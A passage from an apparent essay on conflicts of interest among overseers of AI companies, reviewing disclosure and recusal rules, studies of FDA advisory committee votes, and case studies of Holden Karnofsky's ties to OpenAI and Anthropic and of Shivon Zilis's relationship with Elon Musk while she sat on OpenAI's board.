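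A researcher must report an interest in a listed company if payments from the past twelve months and the current value of any shares together exceed $5,000. For an unlisted company, the researcher must report payments above $5,000 and any shares or stock options, whatever their value (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018). The interests of a spouse and dependent children count too. The eCFR gives the same definition for research under government contracts.

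This rule is much stricter than the $120,000 threshold that the stock exchanges and the SEC use, and it is stricter still for unlisted companies because it is hard to tell what their shares will be worth. It is no broader on personal ties. If a similar rule covered people who test AI models, a tester would have to tell their employer if their spouse owned a single share in an unlisted AI developer, but not if a brother or an unmarried partner had founded it.

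Medical journals ask for more. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) publishes a disclosure form that its member journals require authors to complete and that other journals have adopted. ACNR's *Author Disclosure*, one journal's version, asks authors to list all support for the work, however long ago they received it, and all other relevant relationships from the past 36 months. Authors must define relevance broadly, so someone writing about how common high blood pressure is should declare ties to every maker of blood pressure drugs, even if the article mentions no drug. The form also states that a disclosure does not necessarily indicate bias. Journals normally publish the answers, so the public as well as the editor learns of the interests.

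Journals have stricter conflict-of-interest rules for peer reviewers than for authors. Under ICMJE's *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, authors with a conflict can publish if they disclose it. Reviewers must tell the editor about any relationship that could bias them, and should decline the manuscript if there is a potential for bias. An overseer of AI companies is more like a reviewer than an author, because both judge other people's work.

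### Experts who advise a drug regulator

Recusal is harder for scientific advisory committees than for IRBs, because the most useful experts have often worked with the companies whose products the committee discusses. The FDA has about 30 such committees. Their members advise the agency, often by vote, on questions such as whether to approve a new drug, but the agency makes the final decision.

*FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the FDA screens committee members. Before a meeting, members fill in a confidential form. FDA staff check it for financial conflicts, including those of spouses and children, and for what the agency calls appearance issues. These can arise if a member has a close relationship with a company involved in the meeting, or with someone whose finances the committee's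 advice could affect. If staff find either, they recuse the member or let the member take part because the committee needs them. Under the agency's 2016 draft guidance, *Procedures for Evaluating Appearance Issues and Granting Authorizations for Participation*, a relationship can disqualify a member who has no financial interest, and few other rules in this field cover friendships so directly.

Most meetings need very few of these steps. The two committees that review opioids met 17 times between June 2018 and May 2025 and issued 496 invitations to members. There were 15 recusals, one financial waiver and seven authorizations for appearance issues. The FDA granted the waiver to a member with between $25,000 and $50,000 of shares in two competing firms because it thought the shares were too small a part of the member's investments to matter.

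The FDA must publish a financial waiver at least 15 days before the meeting, with the size of the interest and the reasons for allowing it, but officials told GAO that ethics regulations generally prohibit them from publishing similar details about appearance authorizations. So the public can find out that a member owns shares in a competitor, but probably not that the member is close to the company's chief executive. GAO also found that the FDA had not issued guidance on financial interests that a law had required more than 13 years earlier.

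Indirect ties can go unnoticed, as a study of patient and consumer representatives on FDA advisory committees shows. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) looked at 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38 percent of them, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies that year. At 11 percent, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review. Many of the affiliations were never mentioned at the meeting. The representatives may have told the FDA privately, but the relevant section of the disclosure form, "Other Involvements," takes up about 2 percent of it. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes. They could find only donations that the groups had made public, so the true share of meetings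 with such ties is probably higher.

A disclosure form that asks only about personal income would not reveal that an expert's nonprofit employer depends on a donor with a stake in an AI company.

### Public, partly public and confidential declarations

International advisory bodies differ on who can see a member's declaration of interests. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares three arrangements. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines for the European Union, publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, a standing committee reviews members' confidential declarations.

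The European arrangement makes omissions easier to catch because a journalist or a rival company can compare a member's declaration with other information, and members know that someone might. But a spouse or friend who never agreed to serve on a committee may end up in a public database. Under the WHO's approach, people learn of an interest when they need it to judge a particular piece of advice. That suits a group that meets for one task, but it gives outsiders less time to check what members have said.

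Confidential review probably works best for personal ties, because members may well tell a small committee about a relationship they would leave off a public form. But it depends entirely on the reviewers, and outsiders can't tell if they are lenient. Tucker and colleagues prefer full, itemized public disclosure for the UN's panel on AI, along with a standing committee and recusal rules. A body could reasonably combine the two approaches by publishing members' financial interests and jobs in full, while a committee reviews personal ties confidentially and publishes only its decisions, such as a recusal.

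Declarations also do nothing about pressure from the governments that set up a panel. Tucker and colleagues consider the main threat to the IPCC's independence to be its summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line. Governments can weaken a conclusion there even when members have no interests to declare.

### Whether ties change votes

The FDA committees are among the few expert bodies whose members' interests and votes researchers can compare on a large scale. Pham-Kanter (2014) tested whether members tended to vote for companies in which they had a financial interest, using 15,739 votes by 1,379 members on 1,168 questions from 379 drug committee meetings between 1997 and 2011.

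Members with ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to vote in its favor than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49). If members without ties split evenly, about 60 percent of members with such a tie would vote in favor. For members who sat on advisory boards only for that company, the odds ratio was 4.97, so about 83 percent would vote in favor under the same assumption. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no significant bias.

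These results suggest that a committee should worry more about a close role at one company than about a long list of small interests. They do not establish that the ties caused the votes, because companies are likely to choose advisors who already think well of their products. Either way, the committee will hear more favorable views than it would from a neutral selection of experts.

Cooper and Golec studied the same committees and got weaker results. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019), they found only a weak positive link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict, and a negative link under a broader definition. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their ties did. They also studied a law that, in practice, kept people with conflicts off the committees. After it took effect, the average expertise of members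 fell sharply, and the committees voted for approval more often. Along with any bias, the law seems to have removed some of the members best able to identify a drug's problems.

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (2026) reviews 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022. It found mixed evidence of a link between committee members' financial ties and their votes, with some studies finding no significant link. The evidence on members of the public who speak at the meetings is much more consistent. Those with financial ties had three to six times the odds of speaking in favor of the drug. Mass General Brigham's *Positive Experiences, Conflicts of Interest Dominate FDA Drug Advisory Meetings* reports similar results from 1,481 testimonies given between 2015 and 2023.

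The difference is not surprising, because the FDA screens members and recuses some of them but only encourages public speakers to disclose their interests. Companies also pay some speakers' travel costs. The studies of members therefore measure the bias that remains after screening, and they may understate the bias on a committee that did no screening.

### When disclosure helps

The coin-jar finding that disclosure made advisors more biased has held up in later work, including *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). But the advisors in that experiment could not get rid of the conflict, while people outside the lab can often refuse a consulting contract or sell their shares.

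Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, tested whether this matters. They had advisors tell other people how many dots in a large grid were filled in. The advisors knew the answer. The people they advised saw only a small corner of the grid and earned $5 for a nearly correct estimate.

In the first of three experiments, 97 advisors had an unavoidable conflict of interest because they earned more if the estimate was too high. Disclosure again backfired. Advisors who had to disclose how they were paid overstated the number of dots, which was 409, by an average of 92, compared with 29 for those who did not.

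In the second experiment, 101 advisors chose between earning $10 if the estimate was at least 100 dots too high and earning $5 if it was accurate. When advisors knew their choice would stay secret, 63 percent took the $10 option, which created a conflict of interest. When they had to disclose their choice, 33 percent did. The average overstatement fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who got the answer right rose from 14 to 35 percent. Most of the advisors who turned down the conflict gave ethical reasons, although they earned less on average than those who accepted it.

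The third experiment involved 248 university alumni as advisors and added a group who could choose whether to disclose. Of this group, 23 percent accepted the conflict, compared with 16 percent under compulsory disclosure and 39 percent with no disclosure. Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well as compulsory disclosure because the people receiving the advice learned when an advisor had declined to disclose. A blank entry in a real committee's register could have the same effect, but only if readers can tell whether the member refused to disclose or had nothing to report.

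Field evidence on this deterrent effect is less encouraging. Since 2010, US law has required public disclosure of payments from drug and device companies to doctors. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews earlier work and reports that the law had little effect on the average payment and led companies to pay larger sums to fewer doctors. In Massachusetts, however, a disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug. Few patients look at the information. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) describes a study in which only 8 percent of participants managed to find their own doctor on a public website of payments.

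Sah's review also shows that the way people learn of a conflict affects how they respond to it. On a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut, a man offered more than 250 passengers either $5 or a lottery ticket worth less on average. Eight percent chose the lottery when he made no recommendation, and 20 percent when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, they trusted him less, but 42 percent chose it. The passengers said they did not want to suggest he was biased or cost him his bonus. In a version of the dice experiment, 84 percent followed the bad advice when the advisor disclosed the conflict in person, compared with 52 percent when a third party disclosed it.

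Disclosure can even increase trust, if people take it as a sign of expertise. Sah and colleagues analyzed recordings of more than 250 consultations in which surgeons told men that they had prostate cancer. Of the patients whose surgeons disclosed a bias towards surgery, 71 percent chose surgery, compared with 26 percent of the others. Surgeons may have disclosed the bias more often to patients who already seemed suited to an operation, so the gap probably overstates the effect. In a randomized experiment with about 450 men, in which an actor played the surgeon, the gap was smaller (74 percent compared with 65 percent), and the men who heard the disclosure trusted the surgeon's expertise more.

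### An expert committee on AI

The studies of votes apply best to a committee deciding whether one company may release one model. A member with a paid role at that company is a clear candidate for recusal, while a member who has consulted for several competing developers may be a smaller worry. But if the committee is considering a rule for the whole industry, such as compulsory testing before release, the developers may all want the same outcome, and ties to several of them would no longer offset each other.

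Committees that write reports, such as the UN panel, are harder to study because there are no individual votes to count. Influence may show up in which risks get a chapter and which studies the authors cite. Members also bring convictions that no register of interests would list. The National Academies' *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a chapter on the FDA's committees, calls such convictions "intellectual bias" and treats them as a separate problem from money. Experts on AI risk often have strong public views about how dangerous the technology is. Treating a view as a conflict of interest would be a mistake, because a panel of people without views would know very little. Choosing members who disagree with each other is a better remedy.

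The experiments on avoidable conflicts give a good reason to ask for declarations before appointing anyone. A candidate who knows that the public will see a consulting contract may end it or turn down the next one. Disclosure doesn't deter ties that candidates can't undo or are unlikely to give up, such as a former job or a marriage, and it may do harm if the member announces the tie in person. A member who opens a discussion by saying that they used to run safety research at a leading developer gives the other members a reason to defer to them. It would be safer for the staff to circulate the declarations in writing and for the chair to take members' views privately before the discussion.

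Strict exclusion would probably deprive an AI committee of more expertise than it did the FDA's committees, because few qualified people have no history with the developers. A committee can limit the loss by copying institutional review boards, which let a conflicted member answer questions and then leave.

None of the vote studies covered marriages or friendships. Sah reports that people also feel pressure to follow a conflicted advisor when the conflict is not financial, but those experiments involved strangers. The case for recusing a member whose spouse or closest friend works at a developer therefore rests mainly on the reasoning of judges such as Strine about loyalty, and no vote counts show how large the effect would be.

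## Holden Karnofsky on OpenAI's board, and his marriage to an Anthropic founder

Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017 under a grant agreement, while he was engaged to Daniela Amodei, the sister of an OpenAI researcher. Amodei later took a job at OpenAI and then helped found its competitor Anthropic. The engagement was public from the start, which makes the case nearly the opposite of James Craigie's hidden friendship at Church & Dwight. It gives a fair idea of how much voluntary disclosure can do.

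### A grant with a board seat

In early 2017 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which he had co-founded with Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old, approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership. Under the terms in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), OpenAI would get $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join its board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for more research on alignment and on the policy problems AI might cause.

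Open Philanthropy took no equity in OpenAI. It said the grant was much larger than its others in the field partly because it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any organization that worked only on reducing risks.

Two sentences near the end of the page disclosed the relationships. One said that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisors to Open Philanthropy and "live in the same house as Holden". The other said that "Holden is engaged to Dario's sister Daniela." (Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.) Few rules would have required these disclosures. Even a charity's public tax return would not normally have covered an engagement to a researcher's sister.

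The disclosure also lets readers re-examine the reasoning behind the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organizations that best fitted its criteria, and that this judgment relied largely on its technical advisors. At least two of those advisors worked at OpenAI. Open Philanthropy did not say which advisors it had relied on, so these two may not have been involved, but the page did not mention a recusal by them or by Karnofsky.

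Karnofsky's board seat created another problem that the disclosures did not address. Open Philanthropy planned to decide whether to renew its grant partly by asking whether its involvement was helping OpenAI. That involvement consisted mostly of Karnofsky's work as a director, so the organization he led would be evaluating his work.

Open Philanthropy expected the "informal relationships" between the two staffs, and their shared home city, to make communication easier. That is plausible, since a director who lives with two researchers probably hears about a laboratory's problems sooner than one who relies on board papers. But that director may also find it harder to vote against those researchers.

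Nobody has shown that the ties influenced the grant. Some later critics accepted that Karnofsky sincerely expected it to do good but argued that this was irrelevant. They said it was far from obvious that giving $30 million to a developer of advanced AI would make the world safer, and that a personal tie can sway a decision that could reasonably go either way without anyone noticing. On its own page about the grant, Open Philanthropy made its case in detail and admitted that OpenAI's early statements about openness had worried it, so readers who distrusted its judgment could at least examine its arguments.

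### The disclosure goes out of date

In August 2017, five months after the grant, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures and took down most of the old ones. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the organization's thinking about what to share had changed and that some disclosures seemed to intrude needlessly on the privacy of staff and grantees. Open Philanthropy left a few up where people had already discussed the tie elsewhere or where readers needed the disclosure to understand the grant. The OpenAI disclosure, which covered Karnofsky's own tie, was one of them.

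Staff who investigate grants still have to disclose relationships internally, and the people who approve the grants consider those relationships. Open Philanthropy argues that a ban on grants to personal connections would rule out some of its best opportunities. The privacy argument also has some merit, since a grantee's partner has not agreed to appear on a public website. But after the change, an outsider could no longer tell whether a grant involved no personal ties or ties that Open Philanthropy had considered and accepted.

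Open Philanthropy later adopted more thorough internal rules. According to a public summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, it asks these staff to list family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update the list at least once a year. Its lawyers then decide which conflicts need action, such as telling the other approvers, bringing in an independent reviewer or recusing the person. One of its examples of a conflict is a staff member whose spouse is an executive at a grantee. The list covers more of a person's private life than the stock exchanges' tests do. However, the policy applies only to what staff do for Open Philanthropy, so it was up to OpenAI's board to regulate what Karnofsky did as its director.

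Karnofsky married Daniela Amodei in August 2017, after the grant, according to the *Holden Karnofsky* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki, which reproduces a Wikipedia article. She joined OpenAI in 2018 and became a vice president there, and her brother, Dario Amodei, became a vice president in 2019. Karnofsky, an OpenAI director, was then married to one of the company's senior managers and was the brother-in-law of another. Open Philanthropy did not update the disclosure on the grant page, which in 2025 still described the couple as engaged.

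No public evidence supports the suspicion, later voiced by some people online, that OpenAI made these appointments to reward a director's family. The siblings have since built one of the world's leading AI companies, which suggests that they were strong candidates without any help. The more practical worry is how the board handled Karnofsky's part in discussions of the company's managers, their pay or their disagreements, which OpenAI has not published.

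In March 2019 OpenAI created a company, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap. OpenAI's nonprofit board, which included Karnofsky, controlled the company. OpenAI (2019) promised in its announcement that only a minority of directors would hold financial stakes in the company at any time. Directors with stakes could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission, including all decisions about payouts.

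This recusal rule was stricter than those of most private companies. But the announcement did not mention directors' spouses, and Karnofsky later said that his wife held equity in OpenAI. It is unclear when she received it or whether the board treated it as his. US rules for federally funded health researchers count a spouse's shares as the researcher's own. If the board did not do the same, Karnofsky could have voted on payouts that would benefit his household, although there is no public record that he did.

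### An unannounced departure

Daniela and Dario Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. According to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025), they left partly because they thought OpenAI under Sam Altman was becoming too focused on commercial products at the expense of safety research.

Some of the group may have asked the board to intervene first. In *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, Willison quotes a *New York Times* report, based on three people familiar with the attempt, that a senior scientist who left to form Anthropic went to the board with other researchers to try to have Altman removed. The newspaper dated the scientist's departure to 2021, slightly later than *Fortune* did, but Karnofsky was probably still a director on either date. The quoted passage does not name him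 or describe any director's response.

If the report is right, the board had to judge a complaint against the chief executive from people who were about to start a company with Karnofsky's wife. Which side he favored, if any, hardly matters, because Strine's remark about the Stanford professors applies to him too: anyone in his position would have had the tie on his mind. The grant page could not help the other directors, who already knew about the marriage and needed a decision about whether he should recuse himself.

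Once Anthropic existed, recusal would no longer have been enough. A director learns about research plans, hiring and fundraising, all of which a competitor would like to know, and almost every agenda item would have affected his wife's company in some way. Karnofsky resigned in 2021, citing a potential conflict because of his wife's role at Anthropic, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Loeber reconstructed the board's membership from tax filings and archived web pages. He places the resignation in the fall but could not find an exact date, because OpenAI issued no press release.

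OpenAI removed Karnofsky's name from its website between October and November 2021. Until then, outsiders had trouble telling who was overseeing the company. In an online discussion titled *Why aren’t you freaking out about OpenAI?*, one reader asked whether he was still on the board, and another replied that the website listed him but might be out of date. Several months, and perhaps most of a year, passed between the departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI and his own. Nobody has claimed that he passed information to Anthropic in that time. Still, OpenAI could easily have published a dated statement, which would have settled how long the overlap lasted and what he had stayed out of.

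Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board on September 8, 2021. Loeber inferred that Karnofsky chose her to take over his seat. A reader commented on the essay that Open Philanthropy's claim to a seat had lasted only three years, so Karnofsky might have nominated Toner but could not have imposed her on the board. The comment seems more convincing, because Loeber's inference is based on the timing and on Toner and Karnofsky's shared employer. Loeber also saw a hint of a conflict of interest in Open Philanthropy's continuing links to both the OpenAI board and Anthropic, though he stressed that he was not accusing any director of acting on one. Toner was among the four directors who dismissed Altman two years after she joined.

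### Advising on safety standards

Karnofsky remained at Open Philanthropy. In 2023 he took leave as co-chief executive and then became director of AI strategy. One of the first projects he wanted to explore was safety standards that AI companies would at first enforce on themselves and governments might enforce later.

By then Karnofsky had a financial interest in two of the companies that such standards would cover, as he repeatedly said in public. In one statement he wrote that he was married to Anthropic's president and had "a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI via my spouse". In an interview he called himself "as conflict-of-interest-y as I can be" with regard to Anthropic.

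In 2023 a reader asked Karnofsky in an online discussion how he planned to deal with his conflict of interest. The reader pointed out that his wife and her brother had become vice presidents at OpenAI after he joined its board, and that Open Philanthropy had stopped publishing relationship disclosures while he was in charge. The reader's larger concern was that companies could easily end up with self-regulation designed mainly to look good and keep governments away, and that a conflicted adviser might unintentionally help them do it through self-deception.

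Karnofsky replied that his wife had pledged 80 percent of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding. She had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. She might pledge more if there was a compelling reason. He said he often disclosed the conflict at the start of meetings if he was not sure the other person knew of it. He would discuss what it meant for any formal role he took, might limit himself to giving advice without formal powers, and might even decide he could not work on standards at all. For the time being he was exploring options and giving non-binding advice, which he thought was appropriate.

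He also expected much of the advice on standards to come from people who worked for AI companies. He argued that their conflict of interest was more direct than his, but that it "doesn't and can't mean they are excluded from relevant conversations".

This is a good argument for hearing from company staff, who know which tests are feasible and what a rule would cost. A standard written without them would probably be worse. Institutional review boards follow the same reasoning when they let a member with a conflict of interest answer questions before leaving the room. Karnofsky also kept advice separate from formal power, as the boards do, and he was unusually frank in saying that he might have to withdraw.

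But the comparison with a company employee is weakened by the fact that people who hear from an Anthropic employee know whose interests the speaker is likely to have in mind. Most listeners would take Karnofsky, a senior figure at a charitable foundation, to be neutral, so knowing about his marriage mattered much more for judging his advice. His advice may also have carried more weight than he acknowledged. Open Philanthropy funded a large share of the nonprofits working on AI safety, and a grantee hoping for renewal has a reason to agree with the funder's head of AI strategy, even one with no formal say over the standard.

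Telling people at the start of a meeting was honest, but Sah's findings on face-to-face disclosure suggest it may have made his advice awkward to reject. Professionals discussing AI policy are probably less easily embarrassed than the participants in Sah's experiments.

Owning equity in two competitors did not make Karnofsky neutral either, since an industry-wide standard would bind both OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear which way this interest would push him, so an observer would not have known how to adjust for it when weighing his advice. Strict standards could slow both companies, or they could favor Anthropic, which has presented itself as the more cautious developer, over rivals that would find them harder to meet.

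The charitable pledge reduced the household's personal stake but did not remove it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million shares and that the founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. If Daniela Amodei gives away 80 percent of a $14 billion holding, she would keep about $2.8 billion. Nobody could have been sure in 2023 that the shares would be worth this much. The pledged shares matter too, because people who intend to give away billions may care a great deal about how much they can give.

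### From adviser to employee

In 2024 Karnofsky became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. He joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, which *Fortune* reported the following month after he updated his LinkedIn profile. Anthropic confirmed to Mathews and Goldman that he was a "member of the technical staff" who reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer. He was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of increasingly powerful models, and on other plans for highly advanced AI.

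The entry on Kris Yotam's wiki describes the same role and, as of March 2026, lists no later move. Karnofsky's wife is still Anthropic's president and now chairs its board. Her brother, the chief executive, also sits on the board.

Karnofsky's job at Anthropic mainly made his existing interests easier to see. He had openly had a stake in the company for years, and anyone who reads his views on AI safety now knows who employs him. His earlier advice on standards is harder to assess. Government ethics rules treat even negotiating for a future job as a conflict of interest, but there is no public evidence that he was discussing a job with Anthropic while he worked at Open Philanthropy or Carnegie.

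Companies rarely announce new staff at Karnofsky's level, and Anthropic was still private. His appointment creates a difficulty within the company, not in outside oversight of it. The Responsible Scaling Policy is meant to restrain Anthropic when a model looks dangerous, which may mean delaying products that its president wants to sell. An employee who thinks the policy should be stricter has to be willing to disappoint senior management, which for Karnofsky includes his wife and brother-in-law. Reporting to Kaplan keeps his pay and performance reviews one step away from his family, but Kaplan is a co-founder with a stake of the same size.

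If Anthropic sells shares to the public as planned, it would have to report Karnofsky's position and pay, which it did not have to do when it hired him. The SEC's rule on related-party transactions normally covers a well-paid job for a director's husband. The rule does not require the company to explain who decides if he and his wife disagree about whether a model is safe to release.

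## Shivon Zilis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's board

Karnofsky served for a time alongside Shivon Zilis, a technology investor who joined OpenAI's board in 2020. Zilis worked for Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, and in 2021 she had twins with him. Her fellow directors knew she worked for Musk but learned that he was the twins' father only in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. Eight months later Musk started a competing company, xAI, and Zilis left the board.

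Most of the public evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk claimed that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had betrayed the charity he helped fund. The firmest evidence about the tie is the emails and text messages from the time that lawyers showed the jury. The testimony is weaker because it came years later from people with a stake in the result, including Zilis, who now lives with Musk part of the time, and Brockman, who was a defendant.

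The dates below come from two of the judge's rulings, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), and from press reports of the trial. The fullest press reports are a *Washington Post* story that Sarkariforms reposted and Gold's *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*.

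| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Zilis becomes an unpaid adviser to OpenAI, meets Musk there and has a "one-off" romantic encounter with him | Her testimony |
| 2017 | She starts working for Musk on AI at Tesla, SpaceX and Neuralink | Her testimony |
| February 2018 | Musk resigns from OpenAI's board | Court ruling |
| 2020 | Zilis joins the board at Altman's invitation | Her testimony |
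| September 2020 | Musk makes his last payment to OpenAI | Court ruling |
| Late 2020 | Musk offers to father children for her as a donor | Her testimony |
| 2021 | She has twins and keeps the father's identity secret under a confidentiality agreement | Her testimony |
| July 2022 | *Business Insider* tells her that it will name Musk as the father, and she calls Altman | Her testimony |
| After July 2022 | The board lets her keep her seat | Her testimony and Brockman's |
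| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, a deal Zilis voted to approve | Court ruling and her testimony |
| February 2023 | She texts a friend that she has to resign | Message in evidence |
| March 2023 | She leaves the board, and Musk starts xAI | Her LinkedIn profile and OpenAI's timeline |

It is uncertain when Zilis joined OpenAI's board. In his complaint, Musk described her as a "member" of OpenAI from March 2019, but according to reports from the trial, she served on the board from 2020.

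### What Zilis passed to Musk

The messages show that Zilis carried information between Musk and OpenAI before she became a director. In 2017, while Musk and the other founders were arguing about how to raise money and who should control the company, she took notes, relayed positions and advised Altman on when Musk was in a good mood to talk. She testified that the founders were "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes".

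Zilis did not treat Musk and OpenAI equally. *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (Lopatto, 2026) describes an August 2017 note in which Zilis recorded that Musk had frozen his quarterly $5 million donation. Musk told Brockman and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever more than a week later. Musk also seems to have suggested that Zilis and two of his other aides join OpenAI's board to give him control of it. Zilis told one of the aides that she had not shared this idea with OpenAI.

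According to Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026), Musk left the board in February 2018, citing a conflict with Tesla's AI work. Around that time, Zilis texted Musk to ask whether he would prefer her to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI "to keep info flowing" or to begin pulling away. She also asked how to "do right by you". Musk answered "close and friendly" and added that he planned to hire some of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's lawyers repeatedly showed the jury this exchange.

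All of these messages date from at least a year before she became a director. What she told Musk after that is disputed. Zilis testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him once she was on the board (Local News Matters, 2026). OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the relationship had put her in a position to pass Musk information, "which she did" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*, 2026). Lopatto, who watched her testify, did not believe she had kept quiet about the Microsoft deals. But the messages that Lopatto and Gold quote from her years as a director are about her resignation, and she does not pass board business to Musk in any of them.

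Musk, OpenAI and Zilis each had an interest in whether she was seen as having kept him informed. Musk argued that he learned the full extent of OpenAI's change to a for-profit structure only in 2023, so it helped his case if Zilis had told him nothing. OpenAI argued that he had known for years, and evidence that she had kept him informed would support that. Zilis also had her own reputation to protect, since passing on confidential board discussions would probably have breached her duty of loyalty as a director.

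Altman and Brockman must have known that Zilis was close to Musk. They copied her in on emails at her addresses at his companies, and they used her to reach him after their own relations with him had soured. As late as 2023, Altman asked her whether he should "tweet something nice about Elon". They therefore knew about her employment tie when she joined the board, and it was part of what made her useful to OpenAI.

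### What the board learned, and what it decided

Zilis said she had not told Altman who the father was because she had a confidentiality agreement with Musk, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's 'Mole' or Mother of Four?*. In July 2022 a *Business Insider* reporter told her that an article would appear that day. She called her own father, who had not known either, and then Altman.

Brockman testified that he learned of it from news reports, while Local News Matters reported that Zilis said she told both men. Both accounts can be true if she spoke to Brockman after he had seen the news. The difference matters little, because either way the board did not hear about it until the story was coming out.

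The agreement explains why Zilis did not tell the public, but it is a weaker reason for not telling the board. She could have asked Musk to let her tell the board's lawyer in confidence. If he had refused, she could have left without giving a reason. Alnoor Ebrahim, a governance expert at Tufts University, told the *Washington Post* that a director who is unsure whether a conflict exists should not be the one to decide. He also said it was unclear whether OpenAI had a clear policy at the time.

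According to Brockman, some directors thought the news was grounds for removing her. Brockman, Altman and Sutskever argued for keeping her, and the board agreed. Brockman said, "We trusted her to keep the Elon conflict under control." Zilis had told him that the relationship was "platonic" and that she had conceived the twins by IVF. By her own account, that was accurate in 2022 but left out the earlier encounter.

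This was a weak safeguard, because it relied on the person with the conflict to manage it. No public record shows that the board asked her to recuse herself from anything or set written conditions. Two of the three directors who defended her were also her friends. Brockman had known her since 2013, and she considered Altman a friend. The Delaware judges who decided *Beam* and *Sandys* would have wanted to know how close those friendships were before relying on either man's opinion of her.

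Musk was by then a frequent public critic of OpenAI, so the board had good reason to ask how Zilis would handle decisions that affected him. It also had reason to keep her, since she knew the field well, she had worked with OpenAI almost from its start, and nobody had shown that she had misused her seat.

### The vote for Microsoft and the resignation

The best evidence in Zilis's favor is her vote for Microsoft's $10 billion investment. Musk attacked the deal and later made it a central part of the betrayal he alleged in his lawsuit. If she had been on the board simply to do what he wanted, she would presumably have opposed it.

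Opposing Musk once is weak evidence of Zilis's independence from him, as with Rankin's vote in *Marchand*. Her vote for the deal also does not show that she kept its terms confidential. Still, it is one of the few board decisions on which her position and Musk's are both public, and they differed.

The evidence on her departure is less favorable. In February 2023 she texted a friend that she had to resign because Musk's "effort has become well known", and that when "the father of your babies starts a competitive effort" and recruits from OpenAI, "there is nothing to be done". OpenAI alleged that she knew about the plan while she was a director, before it was public.

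In a deposition before the trial, Zilis said that Altman had called to tell her he had heard Musk was starting a competitor, and that she had replied that, if so, it was time to resign. At the trial she said she no longer remembered the call. The text message fits OpenAI's allegation, since it reads as though she already knew of Musk's plan and was learning only that other people had found out, but it does not show how long she had known. If she had known for a few days, she did little more than delay resigning, but if she had known for several months, she took part in board decisions, perhaps including the Microsoft vote, while knowing that Musk planned to compete.

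Zilis told a friend that she was "bummed" to leave because the board had let her keep contributing while raising children (Hinchliffe, 2026, *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood*). Asked in court whether she had divided loyalties, she said that she "had an allegiance to the best outcome for AI for humanity". She may well have been sincere, but the National Academies committee's point about motives applies here, because outsiders cannot check whether she was, and even she may not have been able to tell.

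Musk called Zilis his partner and testified that she had been his "chief of staff", a title she rejects. He maintained that Altman and Brockman had misled him about their plans for OpenAI. Press accounts of his testimony do not record what, if anything, he said Zilis had told him while she was a director.

### How the two sides used the tie

Musk's lawyers called Zilis as an insider who had lost faith in OpenAI's leaders. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reports her saying that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT without any communication with the board. She had also been uneasy about a proposed deal with a company in which Altman had a stake. Jurors had reason to discount this testimony because Zilis was Musk's partner. Helen Toner, who had no such tie, testified similarly that she "was used to the board not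 being informed about things". Zilis's evidence on that point is therefore probably reliable, but her tie to Musk made it much less useful to him than the same evidence from another director.

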